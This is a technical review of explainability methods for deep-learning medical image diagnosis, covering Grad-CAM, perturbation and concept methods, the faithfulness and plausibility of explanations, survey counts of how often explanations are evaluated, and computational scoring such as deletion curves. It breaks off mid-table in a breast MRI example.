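# Explainable deep learning in medical diagnosis: why explanations are rarely evaluated and what a common evaluation framework would need

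## What an explanation of a diagnostic model is, and what would make it a good one

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network, a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples. Researchers have trained such networks to recognise disease in chest X-rays, mammograms, CT scans, skin photographs, retinal images and microscope slides, and some match specialists on particular tasks. But nobody can inspect such a network and follow how it gets from an image to a diagnosis, so people call it a black-box model. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the behaviour of these models understandable. In medicine, these methods usually produce an explanation, which is any output offered as an account of why the model gave a particular diagnosis. The most familiar kind is a coloured overlay on an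 X-ray. Developers often attach explanations to diagnostic models but seldom test them. It is hard to decide what a test should look for without knowing how the explanations are produced.

### A network that reports a collapsed lung

Suppose a network receives a chest X-ray and returns a high score for pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has leaked into the space around it. The software also shows the X-ray with a red patch over the upper right lung. The network may not have found the collapse there, though most doctors would read the patch that way. One reason is how the network learned.

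In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network of this kind. It was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for fourteen conditions. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked them against each X-ray. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some X-rays labelled positive were taken after the patient was treated.

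Training starts with arbitrary values for the network's adjustable numbers. The network computes a score for a film, and the training program compares the score with the label. The program then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would change with a small change in each number. It adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this process over the whole set of films many times.

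Any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label will reduce the error in this procedure, whether or not it has anything to do with disease. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. The tube shows up on X-rays taken afterwards, many of which are still labelled "pneumothorax", so a network can score well by detecting tubes. A feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. When a radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team reviewed the network's mistakes, patients without a drain were very common among the missed cases. These patients matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Other networks have predicted pneumonia from the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image.

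If a simple regression computes a score as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, anyone can read the two weights and see what each input contributed. A deep network has millions of weights, and no single one need correspond to a feature such as a drain or the edge of the lung. Non-linear steps between the layers also let some signals through and block others, so a weight that matters for one film may do nothing for the next. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) attributes the black-box label to this combination of many parameters, complicated architecture and non-linear operations.

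### Where the red patch comes from

The patch is a heatmap, or saliency map: an overlay that scores each part of the image by its supposed importance to the output. In medical imaging it most likely comes from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed for convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter yields a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps of the last such layer, written A<sup>k</sup>, and the network's score y<sup>c</sup> for a class c, here pneumothorax. First it computes one weight per feature map:

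$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The fraction on the right is a gradient again: how much the pneumothorax score would rise if the value at position (i, j) of map k rose slightly. Averaging over all Z positions gives the weight of the whole map. The heatmap is then the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

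ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The software stretches the resulting grid to the size of the film and colours it in.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which can discard information about location. Suppose a feature map has only two positions, one over the lung and one over the shoulder, with the value 3 at both. Later layers use only the lung position, so the gradient is 0 at the shoulder and, say, 4 at the lung. The average gradient is 2, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 6, although the shoulder contributed nothing. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, instead multiply the value and gradient at each position, which gives 12 for the lung and 0 for the shoulder.

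How much this matters depends on the network. Some networks, including the common ResNet and DenseNet families, average each feature map down to a single number and then apply one final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position in a feature map, so averaging the gradient loses nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that for these networks the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. The pneumothorax network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined was a DenseNet, so a Grad-CAM map from its last convolutional layer would not have this fault.

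A Grad-CAM heatmap has several limits as an explanation of a diagnosis. Its ReLU step removes evidence against the diagnosis, so a region that lowered the pneumothorax score appears blank. The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers about half a per cent of the image, while the visible edge of a collapsed lung is a thin line. The gradients describe the effect of a slight change in a feature, which may differ from the effect of removing the feature. Finally, the map shows a location but not what the network detected there. A chest drain runs into the chest, so a red patch over the lung may well cover the tube too, and even a map with exactly the right location would leave the doctor guessing whether the network detected the collapsed lung or the drain.

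### Other ways to explain the same film

Perturbation methods, an alternative to gradients, alter the image and record how the network's score changes. Occlusion, the simplest, covers one square at a time and marks the squares whose loss lowers the score most. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour and brightness. As *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) describes it, LIME then hides random subsets of patches, collects the network's score for each altered image, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to those scores. The patches with the largest positive coefficients form the explanation. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses the idea of a fair share from game theory. It measures how much the score changes when a patch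 joins a set of other patches, and averages that change over every possible set. With fifty patches there are more than a quadrillion sets, so in practice software approximates the average.

All three methods work without access to the network's internals, which makes them attractive for commercial products. Their weakness is that hiding part of an image can produce one unlike anything in the training set. If a grey square covers the middle of a chest film, a fall in the score may reflect the unfamiliar square as much as the loss of what it covers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for medical images in particular.

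Some explanations rely on example cases. The software may retrieve earlier films that resemble the new one in the network's internal representation, or compare parts of the film with prototypes, which are typical examples that the network learned during training. A counterfactual shows how the film would have to change for the network to give another diagnosis. If erasing the tube changes the diagnosis even though the lung is still collapsed, the network is using the tube as a shortcut.

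Concept-based methods explain a model in terms that clinicians use. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts with one set of images that show a concept, such as chest drains, and another set that do not. It fits a linear classifier to the network's internal activations for the two sets, which gives a direction in activation space that represents "drain". It then measures the share of pneumothorax X-rays for which a small step in that direction raises the pneumothorax score. This helps answer a radiologist who suspects that the model relies on drains, but someone must think of drains before TCAV can test for them.

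Written rationales are the newest type of explanation in wide use. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, can report a pneumothorax and give as its reason a visible lung edge with no lung markings beyond it. The rationale reads like a colleague's, but a system that learned from radiologists' writing tends to produce the reasons radiologists give, whichever features influenced its diagnosis. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation may be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

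Sources differ on what counts as an explanation. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a framework by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that does not represent agency policy, lists confidence ratings as one form of explanation. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, treat uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanations, because these estimates indicate how reliable a prediction is but not why the model made it.

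### Faithful, plausible, consistent, useful

The FDA scientists judge an explanation by four qualities. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, is how closely the explanation matches what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how closely it agrees with what a medical expert would point to. Consistency, or robustness, is how little it changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a slight rotation of the film. Usefulness is whether it improves its user's decisions or actions. These four are among many that researchers have proposed. Speith, a researcher at the University of Bayreuth, found nearly 250 proposed properties in a preliminary review of 160 publications, though many overlap or go by several names.

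An explanation of the pneumothorax film can easily have some of the four qualities without the others. If the network responds to the drain but the heatmap highlights the lung, a doctor will find the map plausible even though it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) suggest in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this combination may be the worst case, because the person relying on the explanation believes it reflects the model's reasoning. Their paper is about language models, but its distinctions also apply to images. Durak and colleagues add that nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

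If a model relies on a drain or the metal token in the corner of the image, a heatmap that highlights that object is a good explanation of a bad model. A doctor will find the heatmap absurd, but it would reveal the problem, whereas a more plausible one would hide it. Draelos and Carin make the same point about ordinary photographs. If a model recognises a train by its tracks, the explanation should highlight the tracks.

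Experts therefore cannot certify that an explanation is faithful by approving of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by hiding the highlighted regions and measuring the effect on the model's score, and every such test relies on its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and the practical question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of case.

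Researchers disagree somewhat about whether plausibility belongs on the list. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as an incentive of the explainer, since people also explain to justify and persuade, and calls its pursuit in AI an ethical issue. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) defends it on clinical grounds, because doctors use their judgement of an explanation's plausibility to verify a model's decision and catch its errors. This defence works only if the heatmap is known to be faithful, in which case a highlighted patch in an implausible place is evidence against the diagnosis. Otherwise, the doctor can learn very little about the network even from a patch in a sensible place.

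Consistency is easier to measure, but also easier to achieve without explaining anything. A method that marked the same oval in the middle of every chest film would be perfectly consistent. An unstable map does not always mean the explanation method is at fault. When the film is rotated by a few degrees, the network itself may switch from one feature to another even though its score hardly changes, and a faithful map would then have to change too.

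An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the explanations than without, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, yet every explanation would misdescribe the model. Conversely, a faithful map over a large, obvious lung collapse may tell a radiologist nothing new and take a few seconds to read. Computation alone therefore cannot establish whether an explanation is useful, and clinicians need to do the task with and without it.

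### Explanations after the fact and models built to be read

Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME, SHAP and TCAV all produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for a model that was not designed to be understood. An intrinsically interpretable model has its explanation in its structure. Prototype networks are intrinsically interpretable when similarity to the prototypes determines the diagnosis. So are concept bottleneck models, which first predict named findings and then derive the diagnosis from them. For pneumothorax, the findings might be a visible lung edge and the absence of lung markings beyond it. A doctor can read the predicted findings, correct one, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

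Such a design leaves fewer ways for an explanation to differ from the computation, but it does not eliminate them. A deep network still produces the intermediate findings from pixels, and its "visible lung edge" finding may depend partly on the drain. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim until someone proves it, and that these models should face the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc methods.

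### Trust and reliance

Many arguments for explanation appeal to trust, a word that can also cover reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a subjective attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. A radiologist may trust the pneumothorax software but overrule it every day, while another may distrust it but accept whatever it reports at the end of a night shift. Reliance is appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, so a heatmap that makes doctors agree with the network more often helps only if the extra agreement is on films where the network is right. Otherwise it increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

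Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" here. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Karen Jones's account, in which trusting someone includes optimism about that person's goodwill. Software has no goodwill, so on this view it is not a proper object of interpersonal trust. The objection doesn't apply to reliance, because a researcher can count how often advice is accepted or rejected without deciding whether the software deserves trust.

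The field's vocabulary is no more settled. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Durak and colleagues use "explainable AI" as an umbrella term for both post-hoc methods and interpretable models. *Evaluating Explainability* defines explainability as a model's ability to translate its internal reasoning into a form humans can understand, but uses "interpretability" in one place for models with built-in explanations and in another for how easily a clinician can understand an explanation. The paper also broadly accepts a distinction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which interpretation means deriving meaning from something and explanation means describing in detail how an outcome came about. If two papers both report having "evaluated interpretability", one may therefore have measured how well a heatmap matches the network's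 computation, and the other whether radiologists found the heatmap easy to read.

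## Literature surveys: how often explanations are evaluated

Reviewers measure how often researchers evaluate explanations by collecting published papers and recording what each team did to test its explanation. Some reviewers count looking at a few heatmaps as a test, while others count only an experiment with people. Their estimates of the share of papers that evaluate explanations range from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. Most of that variation comes from how reviewers define a test and which papers they include, so the counts agree more closely than the range suggests.

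### Sixty-one studies of dental images

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in April and May 2026 for studies that applied machine learning to images of the teeth and jaws and included some kind of explanation. They screened 1,093 records and kept 61 studies from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 36 used Grad-CAM, and 46 relied on post-hoc methods alone.

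The reviewers assigned each study one main type of evaluation. In 27 studies it was qualitative, which in practice means that somebody looked at the heatmaps and described them. In 12, experts or clinicians reviewed the explanations. Eight studies used some quantitative analysis, and six used formal localisation, which measures how well the highlighted area matches a lesion or region that someone has marked on the image. Of the other eight, three used feature-importance analysis, two assessed usability, two used ablation and one used a questionnaire.

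A heatmap can be interpreted in more than one way. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine* (2023), a review of MR, CT and PET studies, describes a network trained to predict the tissue type of lung cancers from CT scans. The network's Grad-CAM maps highlighted the area around the tumour as well as the tumour itself. The team that trained it suggested that this area contained microscopic disease. The reviewers thought it more likely that Grad-CAM's coarse grid caused the highlighting, since CT cannot resolve disease that small. Inspecting the map cannot settle which interpretation is right, but hiding the surrounding tissue and rescoring the scan would at least have shown whether the network was using it.

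Al-Hammad and colleagues also recorded individual practices, and a study could include more than one. In 56 of the 61 studies, the team checked, mostly by eye, that the highlighted area was in a plausible place, which is the source of the figure of over 90 per cent. Clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies. Sixteen included a reader study, but in the review that term covers any structured evaluation in which people assessed cases or model outputs. A comparison of dentists' accuracy with the network's could qualify even if no dentist saw a heatmap. Three teams assessed usability and one measured clinicians' trust.

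Al-Hammad and colleagues report that none of the 61 teams tested faithfulness. This result depends partly on their definition. The eight quantitative studies included, for example, analyses of how the highlighted areas were distributed, but the reviewers decided that none of the eight was a formal faithfulness test. The two ablations are harder to classify. An ablation removes something and measures what is lost. Removing the part of the image that the heatmap highlights tests faithfulness. In machine-learning papers, though, "ablation" often means removing a component of the network to see whether accuracy falls. That may justify the network's design, but it doesn't test the heatmap. Both of the dental models had explanatory parts built in, so their developers may well have been removing components. Even if a more generous reviewer had counted both ablations, the total would have been only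 two studies out of 61.

The same review uses a looser standard elsewhere. It credits three teams with evaluating their explanations through a feature-importance analysis, but all three used SHAP, which itself ranks features by importance, so the supposed evaluation may just be the explanation again.

### Earlier counts of medical papers

*Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Surgery* (Zhang, Weng and Lund, 2022), an older and smaller survey, found a lower rate of evaluation. It examined 27 papers from 2019 to 2021, 22 on diagnosis and five on surgery. Only three evaluated their explanations, all with medical experts. Three physicians checked the links between diseases and symptoms that one system relied on, 14 pathologists assessed a system for diagnosing colorectal cancer, and medical experts tried a tool that explains a breast cancer case by showing similar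 ones.

In one of the remaining 24 papers, the developers of a network for lung nodules compared its heatmaps with those of three other methods, but Zhang and colleagues still recorded no evaluation. They believe that evaluation can only be qualitative because it relies on human cognition, and this view may have led them to discount anything a computer could measure. Their sample also extends beyond deep learning. Ten of the 27 teams used convolutional networks, and many of the others used simpler models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

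*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* reports figures for medical imaging alone, from an ongoing review of 102 works that applied or proposed explanation methods. Researchers used only computational metrics in 35 per cent of the works, asked physicians to judge plausibility in 8 per cent, and did both in 5 per cent. More than half of the works therefore had neither kind of evaluation, but the exact share depends on whether the 8 per cent includes the 5, which the wording leaves unclear. If it does, 57 per cent had neither and physicians took part in 8 per cent. If it does not, the figures are 52 and 13 per cent.

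The 35 per cent counts both tests of faithfulness, which hide parts of the image, and tests of plausibility, which measure overlap with a region a doctor has outlined. It is therefore not a rate of faithfulness testing alone.

Larger surveys from the same period do not report how often explanations are evaluated. van der Velden, Kuijf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, sorted 223 papers by explanation technique, type of scan and body part. They discuss evaluating explanations with domain experts, laypeople or a computed proxy, but do not count how many of the 223 papers did so. The 2023 radiology review covers 75 studies and concludes that quality assessment is rare and that most comparisons between methods rely on visual inspection, but it gives examples rather than a count. In one exception, three radiologists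 read spinal MR scans without the model's maps and then, four weeks later, with them.

In *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) surveyed 71 papers from 2017 to 2021 on tables of patient data and signals recorded over time, such as heart traces, rather than images. They found that several teams applied an explanation method without assessing the result at all. They accept three kinds of assessment: agreement with medical knowledge, agreement between several methods or models, and formal quality assessment by metrics or clinicians' ratings.

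Di Martino and Delmastro call agreement between methods "consistency" and list 15 papers under it. The FDA scientists use the same word for stability when the input changes slightly. Agreement is fairly weak evidence, because two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model, but a comparison can still expose a bad method. Ward and colleagues, whose work is among the 15, used drug-dispensing records and other patient data to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. They added columns of random whole numbers to the data, which a sound method should rank last. One common measure of importance for tree-based models ranked some of these columns as relevant.

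### Studies that asked people

Counts that include only tests with people are lower, although the best-known figures need to be interpreted carefully. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 for studies in which users had evaluated an explanation. After screening titles and abstracts and excluding papers from other fields, they had 274 healthcare papers to examine closely. Of these, 84 contained no evaluation with users, and in another 39 the researchers had not evaluated the explanation itself.

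More papers were then excluded: 19 in which a person had simulated the AI, 19 that lacked important details about the study, 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge (such as people with no medical training judging predictions of breast cancer), 12 that had no AI component, and one that had not been peer reviewed. This left 82 papers.

Among all healthcare papers that offer an explanation, the share that test it with users is probably lower than the 30 per cent found in this review (82 out of 274), although the review cannot establish how much lower. The 274 papers had already been selected as likely user studies, because the search terms included words such as "user", "experiment" and "evaluation", and the reviewers had discarded papers whose abstracts showed that nobody evaluated the explanation. Even in this selected group, most papers did not test explanations with users. The same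 limit applies to a 2026 review of 51 clinician-centred studies. It included only studies that involved clinicians, so it cannot be used to estimate how many others left them out.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is a survey from outside medicine. The team worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase about testing with people in the title or abstract. The team read these 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237. That is 0.7 per cent of the 18,254 papers.

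The calculation assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers, which nobody read, contains a human study. Its result therefore depends on how well the search phrase found such studies. The phrase required a word such as "human" or "user" immediately before, or one word away from, a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that reported "a user study with ten radiologists" or a reader study would not match unless it also used one of the listed combinations.

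The healthcare review suggests how large the undercount may be. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, and one field is unlikely to account for almost two-thirds of all the human studies of explanations ever published. They also excluded 967 candidate papers from other fields. If those papers had qualified after close reading at the same rate as the healthcare ones, they would have added about 290 studies, for a total of roughly 370, or 2 per cent of the papers in the Scopus search. This estimate is crude because the two teams used different databases and criteria, but it is within the range that Suh and colleagues allow for. They note that if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the rate would still be only 7 per cent.

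Another reason the 18,254 papers are a poor denominator is that they were included for mentioning explainable AI in their abstracts, whether or not they offered an explanation that someone could test. Suh and colleagues excluded reviews, but they identified off-topic papers only among the 253. Nauta and colleagues (2023) found a higher rate of evaluation by reading a defined set of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. As Suh and colleagues report, one in five of those papers included an evaluation with users, and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few chosen examples. Smaller surveys found that none of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI included empirical testing with people, and that 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, had no user testing.

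The quality of the human studies is a separate problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers do not give the number of participants. Some teams relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students although they intended the method for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Participants often only had to say whether they found a method explainable, or choose between it and an obviously defective alternative. A positive answer is very weak evidence that an explanation would help anyone make a diagnosis.

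### Counts of explanations, not of tests

Some reviewers count how many studies include an explanation method, which readers can easily mistake for how many evaluate one. Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, found an explanation method in 40 of 213 studies (19 per cent). Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, found an explanation method in 47 of 127 studies that used photographs of the mouth (37 per cent). In the oral cancer review, one reviewer did all the screening and nobody checked the decisions.

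These figures show how common explanations are. In both specialties, most published models have none. The figures do not show whether the 40 or the 47 were evaluated, and multiplying these shares by an evaluation rate from another specialty would produce a meaningless number.

Counting only whether a study includes an explanation can even make an untested explanation look like good practice. Brak and colleagues appraised all 213 studies with an eight-item checklist that included explainability, external validation and statistical testing. A team could earn the point for explainability by adding a heatmap, regardless of its quality. The review also lists 15 of the studies with their explanation methods, but eight of these methods are recorded only as unspecified.

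### Why one paper can count as tested and untested

Suppose a paper presents a pneumothorax network with Grad-CAM maps and reports how far the maps overlap with outlines drawn by radiologists. Surveys would classify this evaluation differently, and each classification would be defensible. Al-Hammad and colleagues would record formal localisation, one of the stronger categories in their review. The count of 102 imaging works would include the paper among those with computational metrics. Suh and colleagues would score it as zero, because they explicitly did not accept comparison with human annotations as validation with people. Zhang and colleagues would probably have scored it as zero too.

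Keyword searches can also miss relevant papers, as van der Velden and colleagues acknowledge, because explanation methods often play a supporting role and may not be mentioned in the title or anywhere prominent. For example, a search for "explainable AI" can miss a paper whose team trained a classifier and added heatmaps near the end. Such teams seem less likely than others to have tested their heatmaps. If so, the reviews of medical papers overstate how often explanations are evaluated, while the Scopus search understates it for the reasons above.

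Whether a paper needs a human study also depends on what it claims. An engineer who uses heatmaps only to check whether a network relies on the metal token in the corner of the film needs faithful maps but has no reason to run a study with doctors. Suh and colleagues describe their 237 papers as claiming "human explainability", but the search established only that certain phrases about people and testing appeared in the titles or abstracts. The lack of a human study matters most when a team says its explanation will help clinicians or increase their trust. A missing faithfulness test is harder to excuse, because engineers and clinicians both need the map to match the model.

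The dental results may not carry over to the rest of medicine. Fifteen of the 61 studies concern forensic dentistry, such as estimating a person's age from the teeth, rather than diagnosing disease. Al-Hammad and colleagues also judged 48 of the 61 to be at high risk of bias, and only two teams tested their model on data from another institution or region. Researchers who don't guard against bias or test on outside data may also be more likely to skip testing their explanations. The reviewers also had no standard instrument for grading such tests, and they describe some of their coding as subjective.

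With these reservations, the medical counts suggest that roughly half of imaging papers evaluate their explanations in some way beyond displaying examples. Between 43 and 48 per cent of the 102 works do so, as do 31 of the 61 dental studies, if the other 30 are excluded because they were qualitative (27) or used SHAP's own rankings (three). Much of this work concerns plausibility. The surveys find the least testing of faithfulness and usefulness, which neither a developer nor a doctor can judge by looking at a heatmap. No dental study formally tested faithfulness, only one measured trust, and physicians took part in at most 13 per cent of the 102 works.

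### Whether the rate has improved

None of these teams repeated an earlier count with the same definition, so comparing their figures over time is risky. Zhang and colleagues found evaluation in 11 per cent of papers from 2019 to 2021, and the dental review found at least a plausibility check in 92 per cent of studies from 2022 to 2026. Nearly all of the apparent increase could come from the dental review's less strict definition of evaluation.

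The dental review allows a fairer comparison, because the same reviewers classified every study. They list each study's year and main type of evaluation but do not report a trend, so the following numbers come from grouping their entries by year.

| Main type of evaluation | 2022–2024 (26 studies) | 2025–2026 (35 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative, by looking | 10 | 17 |
| Expert review | 4 | 8 |
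| Usability assessment or questionnaire | 0 | 3 |
| Formal localisation | 5 | 1 |
| Other quantitative analysis | 6 | 2 |
| Feature-importance analysis | 1 | 2 |
| Ablation | 0 | 2 |

The share of studies that judged explanations only by visual inspection rose from 38 per cent of the earlier group to 49 per cent of the later one. Formal localisation and other quantitative analyses together fell from 11 of 26 studies to three of 35. Evaluation by people, through expert review, usability assessments and questionnaires, rose from four studies to 11. The groups are small, and the reviewers gave each study a single label, which hides secondary tests, so the decline in measurement may partly reflect how they chose the main type of evaluation.

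The rise in evaluation by people fits what Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe as a growing focus on human-centred approaches in healthcare. But the number of papers that offer explanations is growing too. More than 60 per cent of the papers that Di Martino and Delmastro collected from a five-year period date from its final year. The number of user studies can therefore rise every year while the proportion of explanations tested stays the same or falls. In dentistry, the one specialty here with comparable figures for earlier and later years, there is no sign that testing overall has become more common.

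## How explanations are scored by computation, and why the scores disagree

A program can score a heatmap by measuring how closely it matches a doctor's outline of the disease, or by hiding the highlighted parts of the image and recording how the network's output changes. It can also alter the image slightly, or the network drastically, and measure how much the map changes. These procedures measure different things, and even two meant to measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the network relied on, can rank the same maps in opposite orders.

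An invented example is small enough to work through by hand. An X-ray has four equal patches: one shows the metal marker in the corner of the film, one shows a lesion, and two are empty. The network's score is

$$s = 0.05 + 0.6\,m + 0.3\,l$$

where m is 1 if the marker is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and l is the same for the lesion. The whole image scores 0.95, and the marker counts for twice as much as the lesion. Map F ranks the marker first and the lesion second. Map P ranks the lesion first and the marker second. Both put the empty patches last. F has the right order for this network, but a radiologist would rather see P.

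### Overlap with an expert's outline

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the highlighted area with the outlined one. Someone first chooses a cut-off and keeps only the part of the map above it. If H is that part and L is the outlined lesion, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap L|}{|H \cup L|}$$

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If each map keeps only its top patch, P scores 1 and F scores 0. If each keeps its top two patches, both maps highlight the marker and the lesion and both score 0.5, so the choice of cut-off alone can remove the difference between their scores.

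The pointing game needs no cut-off. It counts a hit when the highest point of the map lies inside the outline, and its accuracy is hits / (hits + misses). P scores a hit and F scores a miss. The rest of the map doesn't affect the score. Large lesions are also easier to hit by chance. If the outline covers 30 per cent of the film, a random point lands inside it 30 per cent of the time. Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map, dividing the heat inside the outline by the total heat.

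None of these scores uses the network's output, so F gets an IoU of 0 even though it correctly shows that the network relies on the marker.

*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) points out that experts may miss lesions or include healthy tissue in their outlines. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attribution maps tend to follow whatever is visually prominent, and brain lesions on MRI often stand out. A map could therefore overlap with a lesion that the network hardly used.

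### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests that need no outline. In the deletion test, a program hides parts of the image one after another, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's score after each step. If the map has found what drives the score, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. With K equal steps, and s<sub>k</sub> as the score after k of them, the area is

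$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

| Patches hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map F (marker first) | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2375 |
| Map P (lesion first) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3125 |

F has the smaller area, so by this test it is the more faithful map, even though P overlaps the lesion perfectly and F doesn't overlap it at all. Hiding the patches in random order gives an average area of 0.5. P's area is well below that although P ranks the network's main reason second, so doing better than chance is only weak evidence that a map is faithful.

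In the insertion test, the program instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, and a larger area is better. F scores 0.7625 and P scores 0.6875. The two tests agree here because the contributions of the marker and the lesion are additive.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, on real networks, maps with a few sharp peaks score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion because they restore useful secondary evidence sooner. A map's score therefore depends on its shape as well as its accuracy. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly describes perturbation scores in general as a blend of correctness, compactness and completeness.

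Several other scores are variations on deletion. Region perturbation measures the average drop in the network's output instead of the area under the curve. IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) removes whole superpixels in order of their average importance, and a higher score is better.

### Why hiding a patch can spoil the test

To hide part of an image, a program has to put something in its place. If R is the replacement image and M is a mask that is 1 wherever the program hides something, the altered image is

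$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + R \odot M$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. R may be black, a blurred copy of the image or an average grey. Any of these can cause the problem already noted for occlusion and LIME: an out-of-distribution image, meaning one unlike anything in the training set. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a case with ordinary photographs: if a program restores an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may report a balloon.

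Suppose that in the four-patch example, a black square on any patch drops the score to 0.05. The curve is then 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 for every map. F, P and a random order all get an area of 0.1625, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

Something close to this happened in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026), a study of breast MRI. It used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers trained a network on 792 scans, used 114 for validation and tested explanations on the remaining 116. The network was a vision transformer, which cuts images into patches and uses weights called attention to control how much each patch draws on the others.

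The team tested seven saliency methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout derive importance from the attention weights alone. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine those weights with gradients for a particular diagnosis. The other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the gradient at each position.

They also hid patches in four ways. Two used a black or a white value far outside the range of the test scans, and a third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer leave the patch out of its calculations, so nothing has to replace it. The deletion areas for the five methods that explain a particular diagnosis were as follows (lower is better):

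| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
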